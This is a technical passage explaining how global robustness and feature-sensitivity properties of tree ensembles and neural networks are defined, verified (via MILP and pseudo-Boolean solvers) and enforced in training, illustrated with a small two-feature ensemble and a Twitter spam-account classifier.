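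The certificate shows only that changes to x2 cannot alter the decision, because a budget below 1 doesn't allow x1 to change. A domain with both discrete and continuous features splits into separate continuous pieces, one for each combination of discrete values. If the budget is smaller than the discrete steps, the proof applies inside each piece, and the decision of a globally robust classifier can depend only on the discrete features. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two fairness verifiers that split the input space by its categorical features in this way. The paper objects that such a definition doesn't allow continuous features alone to change the class, which most classifiers need.

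The exception disappears once the budget reaches one discrete step, which is one changed feature for categorical data or one rounding step for rounded numbers. Izza and Marques-Silva tested neural networks with discretised inputs at the smallest budget that allows any change and found counterexamples in every experiment.

### What success at sampled points establishes

The impossibility result implies that every non-constant classifier on continuous features has points where it is not locally robust. If a classifier passes at every input a tester samples, the tester has missed those points. Izza and Marques-Silva use this to criticise VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verifiers whose organisers sample the inputs at random. They hold that any result there showing a network to be robust must be incorrect. They also conclude that nobody can certify a non-constant classifier as robust,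 if certification means a guarantee around every possible input.

The argument refutes the claim that a model is robust everywhere, but a local certificate covers only one input and one budget. The proof shows only that unstable inputs exist somewhere, so a model that fails the global condition can still have a correct certificate at any particular input away from the boundary. For example, the small ensemble is locally robust at (6, 3) with ε = 1, even though it is unstable at (4, 3).

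Local results at many inputs can also bound the share of inputs that are unstable. Suppose that a tester draws 300 inputs independently from a fixed distribution and an exact verifier proves local robustness at all of them. If 1 percent of the distribution were unstable, the probability that all 300 draws missed it would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of the distribution is unstable. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* takes a related approach and describes robustness over the whole input space as a function of the model's confidence at each point.

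Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate this defence and object that a distribution estimated from a tiny fraction of the input space may be wrong, and that even under a correct one, unlikely inputs can still occur. This objection matters most where an attacker chooses the inputs. For sensor noise or other accidental changes, a bound on the unstable share may be all the user needs.

They suggest that future work could exclude impossible inputs through explicit constraints. The plain condition could then hold, but only if the exclusions left a wide enough gap between the classes. For example, if no input could have x1 above 3.75 and at most 4.25, the domain of the small ensemble would consist of two parts more than 0.5 apart. No walk in steps of 0.5 could get from one part to the other, so the ensemble would be globally robust at ε = 0.5. Real domains rarely have a gap between the classes, but a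 classifier can create one by abstaining on the inputs there.

### Abstaining between the classes

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the classifier an extra output, ⊥, for abstention. Their condition is

for all x and x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ c(x) = c(x′), or c(x) = ⊥, or c(x′) = ⊥.

A walk from one class to the other now passes through inputs on which the classifier abstains, so the impossibility proof no longer applies. The band of abstention between any two classes must be at least ε wide. For the small ensemble at ε = 0.5, it is enough to abstain where x1 lies in (3.75, 4.25], which is 5 percent of the domain. The classifier then answers class 0 only where x1 is at most 3.75 and class 1 only where x1 is above 4.25, so inputs that get different classes are more than 0.5 apart.

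A narrower band would not work, but the band need not be centered on the boundary. The band (4, 4.5] also satisfies the condition and replaces only class 1 decisions. This would suit a user for whom a wrong class 1 decision is the worse mistake.

Calzavara and colleagues' construction abstains more often, returning ⊥ on every input that their stability analysis has not proved stable. With an exact analysis, those inputs form the strip with x1 in (3.5, 4.5], or 10 percent of the domain.

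The extra 5 percent adds a guarantee about the original ensemble. With the narrower band, the classifier answers class 0 at (3.7, 3). An attacker can raise x1 to 4.2, where the original ensemble predicts class 1 but the abstaining classifier abstains. The attacker can therefore force an abstention but not a switch from one class to the other. With the wider band, the classifier already abstains at (3.7, 3). It answers at (3.4, 3), but from there the attacker can raise x1 only to 3.9, where the classifier abstains and the original ensemble still predicts class 0. An attacker can force abstentions with either band, so a system that abstains needs a way to handle those cases.

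The difference matters most when someone may have altered an input before the classifier receives it. Suppose the classifier receives (4.3, 3). The unaltered input could have been (3.8, 3), which the original ensemble puts in class 0. The classifier still returns class 1 with the narrower band, but abstains with the wider one. If the alteration was at most 0.5, any class the wider-band version returns is the class the original ensemble assigns to the unaltered input.

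Leino and colleagues prove how local and global robustness are related. If a classifier is locally robust for ε at two inputs in different classes, those inputs are more than 2ε apart. A classifier that abstains wherever local robustness fails for ε/2 is therefore globally robust for ε. The narrow band contains exactly the inputs that are unstable at a budget of 0.25, and the wide band satisfies the global condition for a budget of 1.

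Their method of finding the band is specific to neural networks. It uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much an output can change per unit of distance. If Ki is this limit for the output of class i, and class j has the highest output, the network answers only if

yj > yi + (Ki + Kj)ε for every other class i.

Even if the leading output falls and a rival rises as fast as the limits allow, the rival then cannot catch up within ε. Training penalises abstention, which tends to keep the network's Lipschitz constants small. On MNIST, with an L2 (straight-line) budget of 1.58, the resulting network was correct and provably robust on 63 percent of test images.

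A tree ensemble whose score jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so one has to find the band from the trees' boxes, either in advance, as Calzavara and colleagues do, or with a local verifier that runs on every incoming input. Both methods work on a model that is already trained. If the stability analysis fails to prove that some stable inputs are stable, the classifier abstains on those too, and so abstains on more than the 10 percent in the exact case.

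A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the condition, as Leino and colleagues point out. A classifier can satisfy it by never predicting one of the classes, too. With an L0 budget of 1, the small ensemble is stable nowhere, so Calzavara and colleagues' construction would always abstain. Under Leino and colleagues' condition, the classifier could still answer on 60 percent of the square by never predicting class 0, but a single coverage figure would not show that the class was missing.

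### Requiring confidence

The second repair leaves the classifier as it is and narrows the claim. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define a network's confidence in a class as that class's output minus the highest output of any other class. A network is globally robust for a class at level δ if no permitted change alters its decision on any input it assigns to that class with confidence of at least δ. The threshold is meant to exclude inputs near a decision boundary, where decisions inevitably flip and confidence should be low. For a binary tree ensemble, the absolute score |F(x)| can serve as the confidence.

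Athavale and colleagues use the highest class probability instead, and give each feature its own limit:

for all x and x′ in D: |xi − x′i| ≤ εi for every feature i, and conf(x) > κ ⇒ c(x) = c(x′).

Only x has to exceed the threshold, while x′ can have any confidence. Zhao and colleagues adopted this form for tree ensembles. A boosted model's confidence is the sigmoid probability of the class it predicts, so a threshold on confidence is equivalent to a threshold on |F(x)|. For example, |F(x)| = 3 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.953.

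*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* still limits how far the two outputs may differ, as Katz and colleagues do. Izza and Marques-Silva object that two outputs can be very close but fall on different sides of a class boundary. For example, scores of −0.1 and 0.1 would pass with a limit of 0.3, although the decision has changed.

The smallest valid κ is the highest confidence that the model assigns to any unstable input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen search for it with mixed-integer programming in their tool VHAGaR. Each violation the tool finds gives a lower bound on κ, and the solver's proofs give an upper bound. In one experiment, they looked for the confidence above which blackening a small square at the centre of an image could never change the network's answer from 2 to 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold within three hours. Two methods that only sampled inputs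 missed the most confident violations and arrived at about a third of that value, which is too low to rule out decisions that the black square could change.

Athavale and colleagues used binary search over confidence values, starting at 0.5. They trained a network on German credit data with 1,000 entries and tested input tolerances from 0.001 to 1. They found violations at confidences below 0.7 and proved the network robust above 0.75, even for the larger tolerances. They also report that two other networks, which predicted income and bar exam success, were robust at all confidence values above 0.5.

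The impossibility proof is a reason for caution about that last result. With two classes, a threshold of exactly 0.5 excludes only ties. A continuous network can then pass only if its decision is constant on every connected piece of the domain, unless a region of exact ties separates the classes. If the result does hold down to 0.5, the networks most likely either make the same decision everywhere or base their decisions only on categorical features, which the researchers kept when they prepared the data. In either case, the result would not show that the networks handle a boundary between continuous inputs well.

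### A tree ensemble's score says little about distance

In the small ensemble, the inputs next to the line x1 = 4 determine the threshold. The table gives each cell's score and how far its inputs are from that line.

| Cell | Score | Distance from x1 = 4 | Share of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 4, x2 ≤ 5 | −3 | 0 to 4 | 20% |
| x1 ≤ 4, x2 > 5 | −1 | 0 to 4 | 20% |
| 4 < x1 ≤ 7, x2 ≤ 5 | 0.5 | 0 to 3 | 15% |
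| 4 < x1 ≤ 7, x2 > 5 | 2.5 | 0 to 3 | 15% |
| x1 > 7, x2 ≤ 5 | 2.5 | 3 to 6 | 15% |
| x1 > 7, x2 > 5 | 4.5 | 3 to 6 | 15% |

For any ε up to 3, the first four cells contain unstable inputs and the last two do not. The highest absolute score among the four is 3, so κ = 3 is the smallest valid threshold. Only the cell with score 4.5 exceeds it, so the certificate covers 15 percent of the domain. With ε above 3, an attacker can also cross the boundary from parts of the last two cells. The threshold then rises to 4.5, which no input exceeds, so the certificate is true but covers no inputs.

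Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's definition gives nearly the same result, but the level has to be slightly above 3 because the definition includes inputs exactly at the threshold. It sets a level for each class, so it also shows which class the guarantee covers. For class 1, any level above 2.5 is enough when ε is at most 3, while class 0 needs the level just above 3. No input of class 0 reaches that level, so 40 percent of the square has no guarantee, whatever the threshold.

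This happens even though many of those inputs are far from the boundary. The input (0, 3) is 4 units from the line x1 = 4, but it has the same score as (4, 3), which lies on the line, so no threshold can separate the two. The whole cell with x1 > 7 and x2 ≤ 5 is stable for ε up to 3, but the threshold excludes it because its score of 2.5 is too low. At ε = 0.5 the ensemble is stable on 90 percent of the square, but the confidence condition certifies only a sixth of that.

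A smaller budget doesn't help either. In the small ensemble, the threshold is still 3 at ε = 0.001, because the score jumps at the boundary. If a continuous model's score changes by at most K per unit of distance, a change of ε can flip the decision only where the absolute score is at most Kε, so the threshold approaches zero as the budget shrinks.

The example exaggerates the problem somewhat. An ensemble of several hundred trees with small leaf values can change its score in many small steps, so inputs near the boundary tend to have low confidence. But the threshold depends on the worst case in the whole domain, so a single high-scoring cell next to the boundary, perhaps where no real data occur, raises it for every input.

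### Requiring confidence in both inputs

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that the original condition from Athavale's group is also too strict for neural networks, since it can fail even for networks that seem intuitively secure. They propose a symmetric version, which counts a pair of inputs as a violation only if the network's confidence exceeds the threshold on both. Suppose a network recognises a dog with 95 percent confidence, but altering a few pixels makes it predict a cat with 60 percent confidence. At a threshold of 80 percent, this pair violates the original condition. The symmetric version allows it on the grounds that a user would reject any answer with less than 80 percent confidence.

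The TwoSafe verifier bounds the difference between the network's two runs as well as the range of each run. It handled networks with layers of up to 500 units, about ten times as many as earlier methods for confidence-based global robustness could handle. These results are for neural networks, but the new definition applies unchanged to tree ensembles.

For the small ensemble and ε up to 3, the smallest symmetric threshold that satisfies the condition is 2.5. Below that, (4, 5) with score −3 and (4.001, 5.001) with score 2.5 form a violating pair. At 2.5, only the cells with scores −3 and 4.5 remain. These cells are more than 3 apart, cover 35 percent of the domain together, and include inputs from both classes. For larger ε, the threshold rises to 3 and only the cell with score 4.5 remains. The condition then holds for any ε because all confident inputs belong to class 1.

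The symmetric condition is the same as Leino and colleagues' condition for a classifier that abstains whenever its confidence is at or below κ. It therefore has the same weakness as the narrower band. An attacker can move (4, 5) to (4.1, 5), where the ensemble predicts class 1 with a score of only 0.5. If the deployed program acts on the sign of the score and nobody reviews low-confidence cases, the certificate does not protect against this attack. For ε = 0.5, the four versions compare as follows.

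| Version | Coverage | Guarantee for covered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention on a band of width ε | 95% | Two covered inputs within ε of each other never have different classes |
| Abstention on all unstable inputs | 90% | No change of up to ε alters the ensemble's decision |
| Threshold on one input (κ = 3) | 15% | No change of up to ε alters the ensemble's decision |
| Threshold on both inputs (κ = 2.5) | 35% | Two covered inputs within ε of each other never have different classes |

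Thresholds make it quick to check whether a new input is covered. Once κ has been proved valid, the check is a single comparison with a score that the model already computes. Abstention by distance needs a search through stored boxes or a local robustness check for every input, which can be slow for a large ensemble. A deployed system could accept inputs above the one-sided threshold immediately and run a local verifier on the rest. In the small ensemble at ε = 0.5, the threshold would cover 15 percent of the square and the local verifier would certify another 75 percent.

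## Checking whether a chosen feature can ever change a decision

Abstention and confidence thresholds both leave some inputs without a guarantee. A global claim can cover every input if it instead limits which features may change. The small ensemble's decision depends only on x1, so someone who controls only x2 can never change it, whatever the starting input and however much they change x2.

An ensemble is sensitive to a set of features F if

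there are x and x′ in D with xi = x′i for every feature i outside F, and c(x) ≠ c(x′).

The definition has no perturbation budget, so the features in F can take any value in the domain. The small ensemble is insensitive to x2 but sensitive to x1, as the violating pair (4, 3) and (5, 3) shows.

No useful ensemble can pass this check for every feature, because if you turn an input of one class into an input of another by changing one feature at a time, the decision must change at some step. The check is useful for features that should not decide the outcome on their own, such as a protected attribute or a form field that an attacker can fill in freely. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues give the example of a model that confidently approves a loan for a 25-year-old man who spends 55K and confidently refuses one to a man of the same age who spends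 50K.

Insensitivity to a protected attribute is one of several competing definitions of fairness. An ensemble whose trees never test an applicant's sex is trivially insensitive to it, but may still use other features that reveal the applicant's sex.

### Requiring a clear change

A changed decision matters less if the model was unsure both before and after the change. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with a two-tree model that recommends television shows. Changing one feature from 14 to 17 moves the score from −1.1 to 0.7. Changing another from 6 to 8 moves it from 10.1 to −9.9, which turns an almost certain yes into an almost certain no.

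They therefore add an output gap p. One input of the pair must have a class 1 probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other a probability of at most 0.5 − p. In terms of the score, this means F(x) ≥ δ and F(x′) ≤ −δ, where

δ = ln((0.5 + p)/(0.5 − p)).

For p = 0.15, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, and δ is about 0.62. The small ensemble is sensitive to x1 for any δ up to 2.5, because when x2 ≤ 5 the score can move between −3 and 2.5.

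Without a gap, an ensemble that is insensitive to x2 and to x3 separately is also insensitive to the two together, provided that the domain allows every combination of their values, because one can change x2 first and then x3 without either step altering the decision. With a gap, this can fail. Suppose the score is 1 when two yes/no features are both 0, 0 when exactly one of them is 1, and −1 when both are 1. For δ = 1, the model is insensitive to each feature but sensitive to the pair. Certifying each feature separately with a gap therefore does not protect against someone who controls two of them.

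### One tree is easy

For a single tree, it is enough to compare every pair of leaves with different classes. Each leaf has a box with one interval per feature, as in Chen and colleagues' local check. Two leaves contain a violating pair for F exactly when their intervals overlap on every feature outside F, because an input from each leaf can then have the same values on those features.

The six cells of the small ensemble can again be treated as the leaves of one tree. Two belong to class 0 and four to class 1, so there are eight pairs of leaves with different classes to compare. For F = {x2}, the x1 intervals of a pair would have to overlap. None do, because every class 0 leaf has x1 ≤ 4 and every class 1 leaf has x1 > 4, which proves that the tree is insensitive to x2. For F = {x1}, the x2 intervals have to overlap, and they do in four pairs.

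The same comparison can check global robustness within a perturbation budget ε. The L∞ distance between two boxes is the largest gap between their intervals on any feature. If every two leaves with different classes are more than ε apart, the tree is globally robust for ε. In the example, four pairs are at distance 0 and four at distance 3, so without a confidence threshold the condition fails for every ε above 0. Adding a confidence threshold κ on one of the two inputs reduces the number of pairs to check, since we can skip pairs in which neither leaf's confidence exceeds κ.

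A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves and therefore at most 32,640 pairs of leaves. With 22 features, the check takes about 700,000 interval comparisons, which a computer finishes almost immediately.

### From one tree to many

An ensemble has no such short list of leaves. Ten features with 50 thresholds each can divide the input space into up to 51^10 cells, or about 1.2 × 10^17. A computer that scored a billion cells per second would need almost four years to score them all, before comparing any pairs.

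Even a solver that avoids listing the cells needs exponential time in the worst case unless P = NP. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether an ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. They start from a logical formula made of clauses such as "u or not v or w" and turn each clause into a tree. A tree whose clause is false gives a value so negative that the other trees cannot offset it, so the score is positive only if all clauses hold. Finding an input with a positive score therefore amounts to solving the formula.

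Ahmad and colleagues extend this to sensitivity. They add a clause that holds only if a new variable v is true. The ensemble predicts class 1 only if v is true and the original formula holds. Changing v can alter the decision exactly when some choice of the other variables makes the original formula true, so the problem is NP-hard even for a single feature. It stays NP-hard for any fixed number of features and for all features at once. It is also in NP, because anyone can check a proposed violating pair by running the model on both inputs.

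The clauses have three variables each, so this proof needs trees of depth 3. Clauses with two variables would give depth 2, but such formulas are easy to solve, so the proof does not work for shallower trees. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) settled the open cases in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* by proving that sensitivity is NP-hard at depth 1. They use the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target k. Each number gets a tree that adds it to the score if a yes/no feature is on. A last tree tests a separate feature and adds −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5, depending on its value. This separate feature can change the sign of the score only if the numbers whose features are on add up to exactly k. With the numbers 4, 7 and 9, the ensemble is sensitive to it for k = 13, because 4 + 9 = 13, but not for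 k = 12.

In a depth-1 ensemble, where every feature contributes to the score separately, the check is easy when only a few features have to stay fixed. Varshney and colleagues' algorithm for that case works on the small ensemble, whose trees all have depth 1. For x2, tree 2 adds between −1 and 1 to the score, so the decision can change only if the other trees add up to something between −1 and 1. Their possible sums are −2, 1.5 and 3.5, so x2 can never change the decision. But with more fixed features, the number of possible sums can grow exponentially.

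Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are large, because a table of reachable sums solves it quickly for small whole numbers. A depth-1 ensemble with coarsely rounded leaf values would so be easy to check. The hardness proof for depth 3 uses only small numbers, so rounding would not help at that depth.

### Why global checks take longer

Local and global robustness checks are both NP-complete, but global checks are much slower in practice because a solver can rule out less before it starts. Suppose ten features are scaled from 0 to 1, each with 50 evenly spaced thresholds, and the L∞ budget is 0.005. Around a given input, each feature can cross at most one threshold, so all other comparisons are already decided.

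| Check | Undecided comparisons | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at one input | at most 10 | at most 1,024 cells |
| Sensitivity to one feature | 550 | about 3 × 10^18 pairs of cells |
| Global robustness, all features | 1,000 | about 3 × 10^21 pairs of cells |

Neither global check has a fixed input, so neither can discard distant leaves in advance. The global robustness check also has to decide all 500 comparisons separately for each of its two inputs. In a sensitivity check, the two inputs share nine of the ten features, so only the 50 comparisons on the tenth feature have to be decided twice. A sensitivity check is therefore easier than a full global robustness check, but still much harder than a local one.

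### Building the formula

Varshney and colleagues start from Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP model for local checks, which has a variable for every comparison (1 if it holds, 0 if not) and one for every leaf. For a feature with k thresholds in increasing order, the comparison variables must satisfy

p1 ≤ p2 ≤ … ≤ pk.

Each leaf variable lies between 0 and 1, and the leaf variables of each tree add up to 1. At a node with threshold variable p, the leaf variables on the "yes" side add up to at most p, and those on the "no" side to at most 1 − p. If p is 0, no leaf on the "yes" side can be active. Once every threshold variable is 0 or 1, exactly one leaf per tree remains possible, so the solver only has to branch on the threshold variables. The score is the sum of all leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf variable.

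To check sensitivity, the model needs a second copy of all these variables for the second input. Every threshold variable on a feature outside F must have the same value in both copies, and the score must be at least δ in the first copy and at most −δ in the second. A solution gives a violating pair, and if there is no solution, the ensemble is insensitive to F at that gap.

In the small ensemble, the comparison variables a, b and c stand for x1 ≤ 4, x1 ≤ 7 and x2 ≤ 5. To check x2, both copies share a and b, and only c has a second version c′:

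4.5 − 3.5a − 2b − 2c ≥ δ
4.5 − 3.5a − 2b − 2c′ ≤ −δ

With δ = 0.5, if the solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, it can set a = b = 7/11, c = 0 and c′ = 1, which gives scores of 1 and −1. No real input corresponds to these fractions, so the solver branches on a. If a = 0, both scores are at least 0.5, so the second condition fails. If a = 1, b must also be 1 and both scores are at most −1, so the first condition fails. Neither branch has a solution, so x2 cannot change the decision.

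On large ensembles, this direct version is slow. Varshney and colleagues speed it up by adding constraints that leave the set of solutions unchanged. If no comparison on the path to a leaf tests a feature in F, then either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. In practice, this holds for a large share of the leaves. Subtracting one score condition from the other therefore cancels all of them and leaves a much shorter condition. In the example, trees 1 and 3 cancel and the result is

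2c′ − 2c ≥ 2δ.

The left side can't exceed 2, so for any δ above 1 the solver only needs to look at tree 2. The solver also maximises the difference between the two scores, which steers it towards violating pairs. The added constraints gave a gain of up to a factor of ten. The researchers removed them one at a time and found that the shorter condition accounted for nearly all of that gain.

### The pseudo-Boolean method

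Ahmad and colleagues' tool SensPB uses the same threshold variables but a different kind of solver. Its constraints are pseudo-Boolean, meaning they limit sums of yes/no variables with whole-number weights. Each node has a variable that records whether an input visits it. An input that visits a node must then visit the "yes" child if the node's comparison holds and the "no" child if it doesn't.

Leaf values are not whole numbers, so SensPB multiplies them by a precision factor α and rounds. It rounds up for the input that needs a high score and down for the one that needs a low score. This can overstate the gap between the two scores but never understate it, so an "unsat" result always proves that no qualifying pair exists. A reported pair may slightly miss the required gap, but with m trees, each score can fall short of δ by at most (m + 1)/α.

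In the experiments, α was ten times the number of trees. So with 60 trees and p = 0.15, a reported pair could have probabilities of about 0.63 and 0.37 instead of 0.65 and 0.35. The decision still changes, and anyone can recompute the two exact scores. A larger α gives more precision and adds little running time. On one benchmark, the running time stayed at about 16 seconds when α was raised from 100 to a million.

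SensPB checked one feature at a time, with a one-hour limit for each. For comparison, Ahmad and colleagues gave the Z3 solver a general SMT encoding of the same question.

| Model | Trees | Depth | SensPB, average | SMT, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust training | 4 | 5 | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Diabetes, ordinary training | 20 | 5 | 5.8 s | 57 s |
| Cod-rna, ordinary training | 80 | 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s |
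| MNIST with two classes, robust training | 50 | 6 | 15 s | timeout |
| ijcnn1, robust training | 60 | 8 | 331 s | timeout |
| Higgs, ordinary training | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | timeout |

The number of trees alone does not predict how long the check takes. Checking an ensemble of 200 trees of depth 6, trained on random data with ten features, took 16 seconds on average. For the ijcnn1 and Higgs ensembles, which have deeper trees and more than 20 features, the check reached the time limit on at least one feature.

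The solving time also depends on the required gap. For ijcnn1, it rose from 16 seconds at p = 0.15 to about 1,100 seconds at p = 0.4. This is probably because many pairs satisfy a small gap, so the solver soon finds one, while for a large gap it has to search much longer or prove that none exists.

Ahmad and colleagues also compared SensPB with Veritas, the tool from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*. They had Veritas search for the largest difference between two outputs, which is harder than deciding whether one given gap can occur. Veritas took 346 seconds on Cod-rna, found nothing within an hour on MNIST and Higgs, and ran out of memory on ijcnn1. When they instead compared the largest differences each tool found, Veritas did at least as well as SensPB on 82 percent of the features of the robust breast-cancer model, but on at most 38 percent for Cod-rna.

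Some of the results are useful certificates. The robust breast-cancer model was sensitive to 18 percent of its features at p = 0.15. Changing any one of the other features alone cannot move the probability from 0.65 or more to 0.35 or less, although a change from 0.6 to 0.4 remains possible. The MNIST model was insensitive to all ten pixels checked. The cod-rna model was sensitive to all eight of its features. The published figure for ijcnn1 is also 100 percent, but SensPB timed out on at least one feature, so the figure can cover only the features on which it finished.

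Finding that every feature can change a decision does not show how serious the problem is, because one violating pair of inputs anywhere in the domain is enough for each feature. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead count the affected regions in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*.

### The faster MILP method

Varshney and colleagues tested their tool SViM on 1,290 combinations of binary model, feature and gap, using a single processor core and the same one-hour limit. The gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 must refer to the score, because no pair could violate the property if the gap added 0.5 or more to a probability of 0.5. They correspond to probabilities of about 0.62, 0.73 and 0.82.

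SViM never timed out, while SensPB timed out 205 times and the direct MILP version 153 times. On the 1,103 cases that took at least a second, SViM was on average about five times as fast as SensPB and eight times as fast as the direct version. The timings do not separate proofs of insensitivity from cases where the solver found a violating pair. This matters for certification, because a solver can stop at the first violating pair it finds but must rule out every possible one to prove insensitivity.

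The paper's abstract mentions ensembles with up to 800 trees of depth 8, but none of the listed benchmarks has both. The models with 800 trees, which predict credit risk, have a maximum depth of 5 or 6. The binary models of depth 8 are the two ijcnn1 classifiers, with 60 trees each. Depth strongly affected SensPB, so SViM may not be able to check 800 trees of depth 8 within an hour.

SViM also handles more than two classes. The user names two classes, and in each input of the pair one of them must be at least g times as probable as every other class. Since the probabilities come from exponentials of the scores, that class's score must be at least ln g higher than every other score, which is again a linear condition. On 538 such cases, SViM never timed out, while the direct version timed out on 256. For two image datasets, the researchers checked only the 100 of 784 features that the trees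 use most.

The checks ran faster when several features could change at once. Varshney and colleagues tried up to five features and attribute the speed-up to the two inputs having to share fewer features. Violating pairs are also easier to find, because a pair that differs in one feature still counts when more may change. If all features may change, any two training inputs with different predicted classes form a violating pair. The problem is still NP-hard in general, but on a real model the answer is usually obvious.

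### Looking for violating pairs near the data

A violating pair may consist of inputs that would never occur in practice. On Adult, a dataset of census records, an ordinary search found that the model was sensitive to sex, but its example was an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay and has large capital gains and losses. A developer could reasonably dismiss this case. Chandra and colleagues' breast-cancer glitch is similarly doubtful because it includes a negative standard error, which is impossible.

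Varshney and colleagues use two methods to find more realistic pairs. One ranks pairs by how common their feature values are. For each feature of both inputs, it finds the share of training inputs whose value falls in the same interval between thresholds, then multiplies all these shares together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which an MILP solver can maximise.

This can mislead because it treats the features as independent. Suppose the small ensemble had 100 training inputs: 50 in the cell with score −3, 10 in the cell with score 0.5 and 40 in the cell with score 4.5. For a pair that differs only in x1, the product is largest when x2 ≤ 5, one value of x1 is at most 4 and the other is above 7. Both intervals of x1 are common, and so is x2 ≤ 5, but no training input has both x1 > 7 and x2 ≤ 5.

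The other method uses an SMT solver to find boxes, bounded by the ensemble's thresholds, that contain no training input, and excludes these boxes from the search for violating pairs. In the example, this removes the three empty cells and leaves only one pair of cells, with scores −3 and 0.5.

To measure the effect, Varshney and colleagues took the region around each violating pair where the model's output stays the same. They then calculated the distance from that region to the nearest training input, using only the features outside F.

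| Search | Mean distance to the data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Avoiding empty boxes | 0.31 |
| Ranking by common values | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.17 |

The combined search found a closer pair than the ordinary search in about 86 percent of cases and a more distant one in about 12 percent. For the third feature of ijcnn1, the distance fell from 1.08 to 0.33. On a diabetes dataset, an ordinary search for sensitivity to blood pressure returned an 81-year-old with 17 pregnancies and an extreme insulin value. The combined search returned a 21-year-old whose predicted class changes when blood pressure goes from 70 to 79. This second example is much better evidence that the model has a problem, because it is very similar to a training record with a blood pressure of 78.

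A pair can be close to the data and still be unrealistic. The 21-year-old has a skin thickness and an insulin level of 0, which no living person has. The nearest training record has the same zeros, presumably because the measurements were missing, so the search has reproduced a flaw in the data.

On Adult, the combined search for sensitivity to sex found a pair of inputs describing a 46-year-old craft worker with a doctorate. Sex changes from male to female, but the relationship field is "Husband" in both inputs. The distance leaves out the feature that changes, so it cannot show that the second input is implausible. The doctorate is also paired with an education level of 13, which corresponds to a bachelor's degree in the nearest training record. The trees give the same output for all inputs in the same region, so a more consistent input may exist there, but this would have to be checked.

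This kind of search is very useful to a developer who wants to find and repair faults. Ranking pairs does not change whether one exists, so "unsat" still certifies the whole domain. A search that avoids empty boxes, however, can miss a pair that exists. In the example with 100 training inputs, the remaining pair has scores of −3 and 0.5. At δ = 1 the restricted search would therefore find nothing and report that the ensemble is insensitive to x1, although (4, 3) and (8, 3) have scores of −3 and 2.5.

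Such a result holds only for inputs outside the excluded boxes. An attacker can deliberately choose an input inside one, and an ordinary user may submit one unknowingly if their case is missing from the training data. A deployed system could restore the guarantee by rejecting any input that falls into an excluded box. This check would take very little time, since Varshney and colleagues used at most 1,500 boxes per model, each defined by a few thresholds.

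## Training a spam detector to satisfy global properties

A violating pair shows that a model fails, but the developer still has to repair the model. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a verifier to find such pairs during training and turns each one into a constraint that the next version of the model must satisfy. (Yizheng Chen, who led this work, is not the Chen behind the 2019 local verifier.) The main example is a classifier that separates spam accounts on Twitter from legitimate ones.

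They wanted claims about all inputs because security data keep changing, which can make local checks on test points a poor guide to future inputs. Spammers change their behaviour, and one who knows the classifier can set up an account unlike any in the test set. A property certified for every input still holds after such a shift, but the classifier may become less accurate and miss more spam.

### Monotonicity

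In these classifiers a higher score means a more suspicious input, and class 1 means malicious. A classifier is monotonically increasing in feature j if

for all x and x′ with xj ≤ x′j and xi = x′i for every other i: F(x) ≤ F(x′).

The small ensemble satisfies this for both features, because each of its trees gives the larger value above its threshold. The definition changes one feature at a time, but it also covers combinations. If an attacker raises several increasing features, the result is the same as raising them one by one, and none of those steps lowers the score.

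Monotonicity protects against attackers who hide malicious content by adding harmless content. If they can only increase feature values, and the score never falls when a feature value increases, nothing they add makes the input look safer.

For other features, the direction depends on price. Accounts with few followers are cheap and accounts with many are expensive, so Chen and colleagues required the score to decrease with the number of followers, which means a spammer has to pay for a lower score. They also required the score to increase with the length of the account's name, because in 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names. The score also had to increase with the number of accounts followed and with two measures of how many tweets contain links, and to decrease with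 the account's age.

### Features that an attacker can change freely

A low-cost feature is one whose value an attacker can change to any other with almost no time, effort or money. Eight of the 15 features in the spam-account data are low-cost: the length of the name (from five characters up), the length of the profile description, two tweet counts, two link ratios and two ratios for tweets that mention other users.

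Removing these features would stop attackers from exploiting them but would also make detection worse. On a related dataset of links posted on Twitter, a tree ensemble without low-cost features detected 79.9 percent of spam links. A model that used them while satisfying the high-confidence property described below detected 97.6 percent. The remaining properties therefore limit the influence of low-cost features.

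Stability limits how far one feature can move the score:

for all x and x′ that differ only in feature j: |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.

In the small ensemble, changing x2 moves the score by at most 2, so the ensemble is stable in x2 for c = 2. For x1, the smallest valid c is 5.5. When a spam detector is stable, a spammer who rewrites the profile description can change the score by at most c, however long the new text is. That change can still be enough to flip the decision. For spam accounts, Chen and colleagues set c to 8, which would allow one feature to move the score from 4 to −4, or the probability of spam from 0.98 to 0.02.

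The high-confidence property protects the decision itself. Write p(x) for the sigmoid probability that x is malicious, J for the set of low-cost features and κ for a confidence threshold. The condition is

for all x and x′ that differ only in J: p(x) ≥ κ ⇒ F(x′) ≥ 0.

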